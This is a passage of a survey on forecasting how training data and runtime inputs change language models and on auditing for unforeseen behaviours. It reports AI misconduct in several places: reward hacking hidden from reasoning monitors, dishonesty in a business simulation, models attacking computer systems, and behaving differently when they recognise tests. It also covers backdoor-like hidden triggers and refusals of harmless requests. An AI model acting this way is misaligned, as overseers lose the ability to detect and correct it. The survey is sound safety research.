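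The researchers then added the adapter to 100 new copies with new topics. With Qwen3 4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 without the trigger. Answers from copies without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses at the topic based on a copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not used in its training.

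In a second experiment, each copy learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it. A new adapter reconstructed the headlines with a score of 4.22. It therefore recovered information that training had put together from many documents. But neither adapter could do the other's job:

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
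| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

To use this method on a real assistant, a developer would need adapters trained on far more varied changes. Also, each copy here had learned only one thing, whereas post-training changes many behaviours at once.

The method failed to find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of 100 codes right in each of five models. The researchers compare this to reading a program that checks a password. The reader can see what the program does after the right password is entered, but may be unable to work out the password. An auditor could therefore learn that a model has a hidden tendency to discuss basketball without learning what triggers it.

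Such reports would be more useful if they stayed accurate as training continued. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to say whether its answer would change without a certain part of the prompt, such as a hint from the user. The explanations it learned from were based on its behaviour before this training, and a penalty kept that behaviour from changing much, though it still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Its explanations also changed to match its behaviour when the researchers trained it on other data that altered that behaviour. Without the penalty, however, the model described its old behaviour better than its current one. The study covered one narrow type of question, so a model that can report the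 influence of a hint may still be unable to report an unexpected side effect of training.

### Whether two sources share a feature

An auditor who wants to know how datasets combine has to find out whether they changed the same things in the model. Kocher and colleagues examined a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. They sorted tokens into five groups by which scores rose in the same contexts. One group was about baking, and another was about code but also included "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of capital letters, which came from the headings in the synthetic documents. The two subjects left largely separate traces in the model, and the documents' format left one too.

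Other datasets seem to act on the same feature. Kassem and colleagues found two important features, one controlling harmful behaviour and one controlling refusal, in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. When they strengthened the medical model's harmful feature, the output was often risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. Li and colleagues likewise found similar directions for medical and financial advice. But Kassem and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each model, so their results don't establish that the three datasets strengthened the same feature. A single crosscoder for the original model and all three fine-tuned versions would allow a direct comparison.

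Two datasets can also strengthen the same feature through different circuits, the chains of computation that connect features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes training a small correction that makes part of the original model compute what the fine-tuned version computes. Comparing the corrections for two datasets might show whether both datasets changed the same computation.

Knowing that two datasets strengthen the same feature is not enough to predict their combined effect on behaviour. Suppose each dataset raises the feature by 1, and both together raise it by 2. If the harmful behaviour starts when the feature passes 1.5, each dataset looks safe alone but the combination is harmful. If the behaviour is already at its maximum when the feature reaches 1, adding the second dataset does not increase it further. A forecaster could find out which case applies by strengthening the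 feature step by step in the original model and measuring the behaviour, provided that this steering has the same effect as training.

None of these model-diffing experiments tried to predict an interaction and then check the prediction. Liu and colleagues came closer when they used the similarity of persona vectors to predict how stable a combination of six values would be. However, they did not compare each combination with the separate effects of its parts.

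A more direct method would be to train on A and B separately, add both weight changes to the original model, and test the result before training on A and B together. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which sums of weight changes behaved in meaningful ways. In the toy model whose output is the product of two weights, adding the weight changes gives the correct output of 4, while adding the two separate effects gives 3. The method would still fail whenever training on A changes what the model learns from B.

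### Susceptibilities

Model diffing starts from a trained model and works back towards the data. Singular learning theory offers a calculation in the opposite direction. A susceptibility estimates how much one component of a model would change if the training data changed slightly. As in Lee and colleagues' method for measuring influence, researchers sample many slightly altered versions of the model that still fit the data well. They measure the component in each version, along with the loss on the current data and on the data they might add. For an idealised learner with n training examples:

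**susceptibility = −n × covariance of the component's measurement and (loss on added data − loss on current data)**

If versions with a higher measurement tend to do better on the added data, relative to the current data, the covariance is negative and adding the data should raise the measurement. With 1,000 examples and a covariance of −0.0125, the susceptibility is 12.5, so replacing 1% of the current data with the added data should raise the measurement by about 0.125. Repeating the calculation for many components and sources would show which sources act on the same parts of a model.

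However, a susceptibility gives only the first-order effect of a small change to the current data. At first order, the effects of two sources add up, so a susceptibility cannot reveal an interaction between them. A second-order version could, but it requires estimating how the component varies jointly with the losses on both sources, which is harder with a limited sample. Both versions also assume the idealised learner.

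### Anthropic's research priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which introduced crosscoders in 2024, has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) explains that safety work increasingly needs interpretability now. Developers have to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and predict how future training will affect a model's alignment.

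The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It plans to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, monitor for misalignment that a model does not put into words, and study how models think and how their training generalises.

Comparing a model's internals before and after training has become more urgent partly because Claude models recently attacked real computer systems. Investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking", and written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to that. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

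## How a running system combines text, images and retrieved documents

A model's weights stay the same while it runs, but the system still combines data every time it answers. A question may come with a photograph and a document that a search program retrieved, and either can contradict what the model learned in training. The effects of these inputs are much faster to study than those of training data, because a researcher can remove a document and run the model again within seconds. But as with training datasets, the joint effect of two inputs may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

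### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory measures in bits how much an input reveals about an answer. If a yes-or-no question has even odds, an input that settles it provides 1 bit, and an input that leaves the odds even provides 0. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), divides what two inputs reveal into four parts. Redundant information is available from either input. Each input may also have unique information, which the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives the equations for an image and a text:

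**information from image alone = redundant + unique to image**

**information from text alone = redundant + unique to text**

**information from both = redundant + unique to image + unique to text + synergistic**

Suppose a photograph shows a red or green lamp on a machine, and a page of the manual explains which colour means that the machine is running. All four combinations are equally likely:

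| Lamp in the photograph | Manual | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green means running | Running |
| Green | Red means running | Stopped |
| Red | Green means running | Stopped |
| Red | Red means running | Running |

This pattern is called exclusive-or, because the answer depends only on whether the two inputs match. Someone who sees only a green lamp still has even odds that the machine is running, since it is running in one of the two green rows. The photograph and the manual therefore each provide 0 bits alone, but together they provide 1 bit. Since no part can be negative, the first two equations make the redundant and unique parts zero, so the whole bit is synergistic.

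If the model were shown one input at a time, neither the photograph nor the manual would appear to matter. If one input were removed at a time, each would appear to be worth 1 bit, or 2 bits in total, although only 1 bit exists. The errors are reversed if the photograph and the manual each show directly that the machine is running. Either input alone then provides the full bit, and removing just one changes nothing. As with interactions between datasets, only tests of all four combinations can distinguish the two cases.

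### Competing definitions of redundancy

The three equations contain four unknown parts, so they usually have more than one solution. Suppose a machine runs only when its switch is on and its power is connected. A photograph shows whether the switch is on, a document states whether the power is connected, and each condition holds half the time. Each input alone provides 0.31 bits about whether the machine runs, and both together provide 0.81. If all 0.31 bits are redundant, the unique parts are zero and the synergy is 0.5. If nothing is redundant, each input has 0.31 unique bits and the synergy is 0.19. Choosing between these answers requires a definition of redundancy.

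Williams and Beer defined redundant information by taking the smaller of the amounts that two inputs reveal about each possible outcome, then averaging over the outcomes. This definition can count different information as shared. If the outcome consists of two coin tosses and each input reveals one of them, the definition gives 1 redundant bit, although the inputs have nothing in common. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) found the definition unsatisfactory and proposed a geometric one.

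Much of the work on AI models uses a later definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. It considers every hypothetical case in which each input on its own has the same relation to the answer as in reality, but the inputs may occur in different combinations. Synergy is the information that the inputs together actually provide about the answer, minus the least they provide together in any of these cases. For the switch and the power supply, this definition gives the first solution, with 0.31 bits of redundancy.

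No definition of redundant information can have every property that seems reasonable. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) presents a proof from three such properties: no part is negative, two independent inputs have no redundant information about the pair they form, and redundancy about a summary of something never exceeds redundancy about the thing itself. Together, these imply that independent inputs never have redundant information about anything computed from them. The switch and the power supply are independent, so a definition that gives them 0.31 redundant bits must lack at least one of these properties.

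Dividing information into parts is harder when a system combines three inputs, such as a question, an image and a retrieved document. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-input systems in which all the parts of the information are identical but the total differs, so the parts cannot always add up to the total. It is therefore safer to sort the inputs into two groups and to state which definition of redundancy each result uses.

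### Estimating the parts

In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made the decomposition practical for images and text with two methods. The first calculates the parts exactly when each variable has up to about 100 possible values. The second trains a small neural network to approximate the parts for large inputs such as images, but the answer must still come from a fixed list. Both methods gave the right result for exclusive-or. The researchers also showed that expressing the same data in different coordinates can change the parts, so the parts depend partly on how the inputs are represented.

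*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied the second method to 26 models on four multiple-choice tests. The researchers ran each model with both inputs, then with random noise in place of the image, and then with noise in place of the text. On two tests of general visual questions, models with more synergy were more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. These models also lost more accuracy when the image was removed. Both relationships were weaker on a medical test and on a test of relations between objects. The researchers also repeated the training of one model. Its synergy stayed low while it learned to connect image and text representations, then rose during fine-tuning on questions about images.

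Some of this synergy may be trivial, because the text included the question and a model given only the image has no question to answer. Nearly any question about an image will then seem to need both inputs, even if the model only uses the question to find the answer in the image. Separating the question from the rest of the text would give a better measure, but would add a third input.

Estimates for large inputs can also be far too high. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 different photographs and labels each one yes or no by tossing a coin. Because each photograph occurs only once, it appears to determine its answer, so a program that counts combinations will estimate that the photographs provide a full bit of information about the answer, when the true figure is 0. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that neural networks can avoid this error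 only if the relationship depends on a few underlying factors and there are enough data to learn them.

In brain-scan data, *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) estimated an average of 242 bits before correcting for this bias and 115 after. The bias especially inflated synergy. A useful check is to shuffle the answers, which destroys any real relationship, and measure how much synergy remains.

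### Removing or swapping an input

Simpler tests measure how the model's answer changes when a researcher removes an input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) hides the image, the text and then both, and records how far the log probability of the model's answer falls each time. The Shapley value then divides the joint effect:

**image's credit = ½ × (fall without image + fall without both − fall without text)**

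The text's credit follows the same formula with the roles exchanged. These are the results in bits for three simple cases:

| Case | Fall without image | Fall without text | Fall without both | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and manual, both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Either input states the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Only the image shows the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The first two cases get the same share, but if the camera fails, the system loses the answer in the first case and not in the second. A developer should therefore look at the three separate falls as well as the share.

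*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) calculates a Shapley value for every text and image token, then adds up the absolute values for each input. The text's share is its total divided by the total for both. An image that makes the chosen answer less likely therefore counts as much as one that makes it more likely, so the share measures how strongly each input affects the answer, not which input the answer agrees with.

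Removing an input also gives the model an unnatural one, such as noise, which can change its behaviour for other reasons. Swapping formats avoids this. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gives a model two contradictory passages, one as text and the other as a picture of text, and then swaps their formats. A model that chooses the same passage both times is responding to its content, while one that always chooses the typed passage is responding to the format.

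### When text contradicts an image

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, defined a text preference ratio for questions on which a model gives one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone:

**text preference ratio = answers matching the text ÷ (answers matching the text + answers matching the image)**

Ten models received false descriptions of images, with a warning that the text might be wrong. On everyday photographs, the ratio was 10% for Claude Sonnet, 27% for GPT-4o and 86% for a small LLaVA model. It also varied by task, and for Claude Sonnet it was 29% on mathematics problems with diagrams but 1% on identifying the brand on a web page. Telling models to focus on the image made little difference. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

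Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested more recent models on 499 pictures of strange scenes, with false text describing what one would normally expect. In the last column of the table, the model described the image before it saw the text, and a second step then compared the two:

| Model | Accuracy with image only | Image and false text together | Image described first |
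|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

Only GPT-5.1 did worse with the false text than without it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the prompt with both inputs also included an instruction to prioritize the image. Even a false description may help by directing attention to the relevant part of a strange picture.

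The most important result for forecasting is that GPT-5.1's accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the false descriptions. Gemini wrote them for the main test. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with both inputs was 68%. A developer who had tested GPT-5.1 with only one set of descriptions would have badly mispredicted its accuracy with the other.

The choice of test matters just as much. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that when text and image conflicted, Qwen2.5-VL followed the text 93% of the time on one benchmark and 45% on another. They also found that blurring the images given to a newer model, Qwen3-VL, lowered its accuracy from 85% to 65% when there was no text. When the text contradicted the image, blurring reduced the share of answers that matched the image from 47% to 3%. A small loss of image quality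 can therefore have a large effect when another source gives a different answer.

*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) attributes the model's choice between conflicting inputs to its uncertainty about each input on its own and a built-in preference for one kind of input. The blurring experiment fits the first factor. The second is needed because, as *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reports, models often favour a kind of input they are not best at using. A forecaster can measure the uncertainty by testing each input alone, but has to estimate the preference from cases where the inputs conflict.

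Models can also see the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which women on a beach are playing soccer while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete a sentence about what the women are playing. In cases where a small Gemma model kept a wrong guess it had made from the text alone, it correctly recognised the equivalent of "soccer" in 93% of the images, but rejected false statements such as "the women are playing volleyball" only 16% of the time. In cases where it corrected its guess after seeing the image, it rejected such statements 60% of the time. A model's ability to recognise an object is therefore not enough to predict that it will use what it sees.

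### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Retrieved documents can contradict facts the model learned in training. To study these conflicts, researchers first ask the model a question without a document to find out what it believes. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, count an answer as a belief only if the model gives it consistently under several phrasings and rejects the alternative. They then add a passage that contradicts the belief and see which answer the model gives.

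Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and gave them a sentence with a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in three situations. The last column covers 100 of the questions, with a warning that the document might contain errors:

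| Model | Document shown with the question | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

For the first three models, the instruction matters far more than the choice of model. But without a document, the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they were giving up a wrong answer, which is easier than giving up a correct one.

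Sun, Bai and Dredze got a less reassuring result when they told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89% when the passage matched its belief, 72% when the passage contradicted that belief implausibly and 34% when it did so plausibly. Their contradictory passages were realistic and came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with answers chosen at random. Such an instruction may therefore protect a model from crude falsehoods but fail against plausible ones.

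### What predicts the choice

Models are less likely to replace their own answer with a retrieved document's answer when the subject is well known. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 95% of the least popular subjects and 71% of the most popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Across the five models, each 2.7-fold increase in page views was associated with about 31% to 40% lower odds of switching. For Gemini, though, the difference between popular and unpopular subjects was only 1.5 percentage points.

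*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a better predictor is whether the fact changes over time or is in dispute. Models were less likely to use a document's answer about such facts. This is a problem for developers, who often add retrieval because facts change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata page as the measure, but this is weak evidence against the effect because the questions were mostly about stable facts and the edits could concern anything on the page.

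*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested how well such patterns hold across 31 open-weight models. The basic prompt names the wrong capital for a country, then asks for the capital. Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and reliance on memory. Some small models followed the prompt only because they had never learned the correct capital. In 17 of the models, memory was harder to override for popular countries, but popularity made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model.

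Other influences had no consistent direction. Post-training reduced the Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by 13 percentage points on average, but increased that of the instruction-tuned Ministral models by 21 points. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which one Pythia model followed the statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by up to 39 points in Ministral models. The wording of the question alone changed reliance on memory by up to 95 points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance is "not a stable, model-level property". A forecast therefore has to specify the prompt and the kind of document as well as the model. It is most reliable when the developer measures the balance with the prompts that the system will use.

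### Circuits that weigh the sources

Researchers have looked inside models for components that settle these conflicts. Most have studied attention heads, which control how much each token draws on earlier tokens. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that some heads promote the model's memory and others promote the prompt. A forecaster could compare the strength of the two groups if these roles were stable, but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that they depend on the wording. When a coherent passage replaced a one-sentence contradiction, half of the heads that had most strongly promoted the prompt promoted memory instead.

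*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied cases where an image conflicts with a model's memory. It found a small set of attention heads in the upper layers that push the output towards the image, while other components in those layers, which store facts, push it towards memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) searched for a single circuit that handles contradictions within a model's memory and did not find one. Such a circuit may still exist, because the search method was coarse and covered only attention heads.

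Pan and colleagues give the best evidence that some attention heads matter across different tests. They ran a model on an image alone, a text alone, and an image and a text that conflicted. During the conflict run, they replaced one head's output with its output from the image-only run and measured how far the answer moved towards the image. They did the same with the text-only run, and gave a head a high score only if each replacement moved the answer towards its source. They needed only ten examples to choose 30 heads out of more than 1,000.

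The researchers then made these heads attend more to the image and less to the text, or the reverse. In Qwen3-VL, favoring the image raised the share of answers matching it from 47% to 80%, and favoring the text raised the share matching it from 42% to 87%. Changing 30 random heads had little effect. Adjusting the same heads also worked on three other benchmarks, including one where it raised the share of answers matching the text from 28% to 97%.

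This shows that the heads can control the choice, but not that they normally determine it. The intervention was extreme. It raised the attention scores of one source and lowered those of the other by the same amount, about 30 for the most influential heads and less for the rest. Because the model exponentiates these scores, those most influential heads gave almost no weight to the second source. Applying the change to every head worked almost as well.

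Knowing which heads matter is also not enough to predict which source the model will follow. Without intervention, Qwen3-VL followed the image in 93% of conflicts on one benchmark, 67% on another and 47% on a third, although the same heads could be used to steer it on all three. To predict the model's choice in a new conflict, a researcher would have to measure the heads' activity before the model answers and show that this predicts the choice better than the model's confidence in each source alone. Pan and colleagues used the heads only to change answers and have not yet shown that the circuit can predict them.

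## Testing the trained system for effects nobody predicted

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat it. Anthropic then found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out of the next version, Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 system card (May 2026) describes the case in connection with Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model manages a simulated retail business.

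Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misbehaviour in the simulation, but it was less successful in business because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic is now working on training that improves these skills without making the model dishonest. The two versions also differ in other ways, according to the system card and Anthropic's launch announcement:

| Behaviour | Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7 |
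|---|---|
| Leaving flaws in its own code unmentioned | About four times less likely |
| Reckless or destructive actions | Substantially fewer |
| Refusing harmless requests | Substantially less often |
| Resisting scams and negotiating | Worse |
| Resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it reads | Somewhat worse without added safeguards |

This comparison cannot show which differences came from the removed training. Opus 4.8 is also better at programming and office work, so other parts of its training probably changed too. In its account of the case, Anthropic's only explanation of how it traced the dishonesty to its cause is that it monitors and investigates the effects of different training environments. Anthropic does not mention any pair of models that differed only in this training.

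Andon Labs found another possible reason for the weaker business results. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model did much better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max", Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it reached the limit of its working memory more often and compressed its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget useful information. Andon Labs had also seen deceptive business practices in Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the removed training may not be the only cause of the dishonesty, unless those models had similar training.

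### Why test suites miss side effects

A test suite covers only the behaviours someone thought to include. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This ability could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Nobody knew Gemini 3.1 Pro had it when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

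*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole task runs before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

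Testers can miss even a behaviour on the list if it appears in only a few contexts. Suppose a sycophancy test has 1,000 prompts, two of which are about speculative physics, and training raises the rate of flattery on those two from 0% to 50%. The average rises by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between retraining runs. For the same reason, an overall sycophancy score might not reveal the praise for nonsensical physics questions that Bhalla and colleagues found.

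Rare behaviours can escape a test simply because the sample is too small. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is:

**chance of no occurrence = (1 − p)ⁿ**

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test finds nothing, which is roughly 3 ÷ n. A behaviour that never occurs in 300 trials could therefore still have a rate of about 1%. The table shows what this means for a system that has a million conversations a day:

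| True rate | Chance that 300 trials miss it | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

These figures hold only if every trial is an independent sample of real use. Running the same prompts again does not meet that condition. Suppose a model always misbehaves in one context out of 100 and never in the others. A test with 300 different prompts, each from a randomly chosen context, has a 5% chance of missing the problem. A test that collects the same number of answers by running ten such prompts 30 times each has a 90% chance of missing it.

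Measuring how a dataset changes a rare behaviour takes more trials than finding the behaviour. A researcher needs about 23,500 conversations with each of the two models being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The researcher would also have to train more models to account for random variation between training runs.

### Searching without a list of behaviours

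Developers now use language models to search for problems more flexibly than a fixed test can. In Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.8, an investigator model received a short instruction about what to explore, then created a scenario for the target model. It could write the system prompt, play the user, make up the results of the target's tool calls and write the beginning of the target's answers. It could also follow up on an odd answer by rewinding the conversation and trying a different approach.

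Two investigator models each worked through about 1,300 instructions, producing about 2,600 investigations, most with many conversations. A judge then scored each investigation on measures such as misleading users. The search was only partly open-ended, because people had chosen the starting instructions and the measures.

Anthropic reports average scores, which can hide a single serious case. On a scale from 1 to 10, if one investigation scored 10 and the other 2,599 scored 1, the average would be only 1.003. Someone looking for unexpected effects should therefore read the highest-scoring transcripts as well as comparing averages. The audit also cannot measure how often users will encounter a behaviour, because the investigators deliberately looked for problems.

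Another approach is to train the investigator. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), an earlier project by Transluce, trained models to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour in another model. For one set of targets, the researchers had GPT-4o extract descriptions of abnormal behaviour from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. This meant they didn't have to think of every behaviour themselves, but a manual of human disorders will not list faults that only an AI system has.

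In July 2026, Transluce released WeirdChat, by Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues. *PosteriorBench* (2026) gives WeirdChat's subtitle as "A catalog of unexpected AI behaviors, discovered automatically". Such a catalogue can give auditors new behaviours to test for, including in models trained on other data. But they cannot calculate a detection rate from the catalogue alone, because nobody knows how many unexpected behaviours the search missed.

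Two independent searches would allow a rough estimate of how many behaviours remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by trapping twice and counting the animals caught both times. If one search finds 40 behaviours, another finds 30 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The searches have found 58 together, so about 42 remain. The true number is probably higher, because behaviours that are easy to find in one search are usually easy to find in the other.

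A search can also find failures that users will hardly ever encounter. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives examples of prompts from a search method called RareTrap. These prompts are short strings of characters from several writing systems, with no clear request. The models often wrote that the text was unreadable and that they should stop or ask for clarification, but kept writing. Sometimes they invented a task or repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. The paper presents these as illustrations, not estimates of how common each pattern is. To find out how much such a failure matters, a developer would have to measure how often similar prompts occur in real use.

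Auditors can also ask the model about itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses questions about unusual habits, followed by the first words of an answer, such as "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I", which the model has to complete. This opening makes it harder for a model to deny having a quirk, but it can also lead a model without one to make one up. An auditor should therefore ask the model from before training the same questions and look for answers that only the trained model gives.

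### Detection rates on planted behaviours

To measure how often auditing methods succeed, researchers plant behaviours in models and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told what they are can find them. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not reveal when asked. An LLM judge scores conversations from 0 to 10 for how clearly they show the behaviour, and also checks for places where the behaviour should have appeared but didn't. The second check matters because a behaviour that appears only occasionally is harder for auditors to find than one that appears every time.

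Tools that revealed a behaviour when researchers tested each tool in isolation often failed to help an automated investigator find it. An investigator has to decide when to use a tool and recognise which part of its output matters. Behaviours planted through demonstrations were also harder to find than those planted through synthetic documents, so the detection rate depends on the kind of training data as well as the investigator.

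The results depend just as much on how success is defined. In Minder and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 identified the broad topic of the training far more often than the details, and Goel and colleagues' adapters could describe hidden topics but not find their triggers.

Planted behaviours are also an imperfect substitute for accidental ones, because researchers choose them in advance and tend to choose things that a person can name and a judge can recognise. A high detection rate on planted behaviours is a reason to use a method, but a model may still have side effects when the method finds none.

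### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into three groups and discusses the limits of each. Fixed evaluations measure known risks. Monitoring during training and internal use, along with simulated deployment, shows how models behave in a wider range of situations. Adversarial auditing puts the model under pressure to find weaknesses. OpenAI discusses the related problems of whether fixed evaluation results carry over to real use and whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

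An earlier OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. It found a gap of this kind, but in an unexpected direction, with all six models behaving safely less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

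Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real objective improved the results substantially, and telling them a wrong objective made the results substantially worse. A developer who counts only how often a model mentions being tested could therefore miss its beliefs about the test's objective, which affect its behaviour.

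Anthropic checked whether its audits looked realistic by asking Opus 4.8 to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The model easily told fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones, which Anthropic calls concerning because simulated audits are its best tool for predicting behaviour in many high-stakes situations. The model had more trouble with audits that continued a real coding session and ran the model's code in a working environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real tasks from synthetic copies with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

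A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested, its behaviour changed only modestly. But recognition can distort a comparison between two models. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 2% when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 6%. If new training data change only the share of tests it recognises, raising it to 90%, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The data would seem to have more than halved the misbehaviour, although the rate in real use would still be 10%.

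### A penalty that hid the behaviour

Training can also make a measure unreliable by acting on it directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

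Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the figures would be:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
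|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem grew. Shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, and the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth, far less than the suspicious words did. In a comparable run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, suspicious words stayed about as frequent. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in suspicious words, although it comes from a single pair of small runs.

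In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can easily expose the reasoning to scoring by accident, as Anthropic did in about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes.

The same problem can arise when developers select data. If a developer uses a classifier to remove flattering answers from the training data, the flattery that remains will be the kinds the classifier doesn't recognise. Testing the finished model with the same classifier would make the filtering look more effective than it was. A developer should therefore keep at least one measure out of both data selection and training, and check that measure against something the model does, such as whether its code solves the problem.

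### What an evaluation of data effects would need

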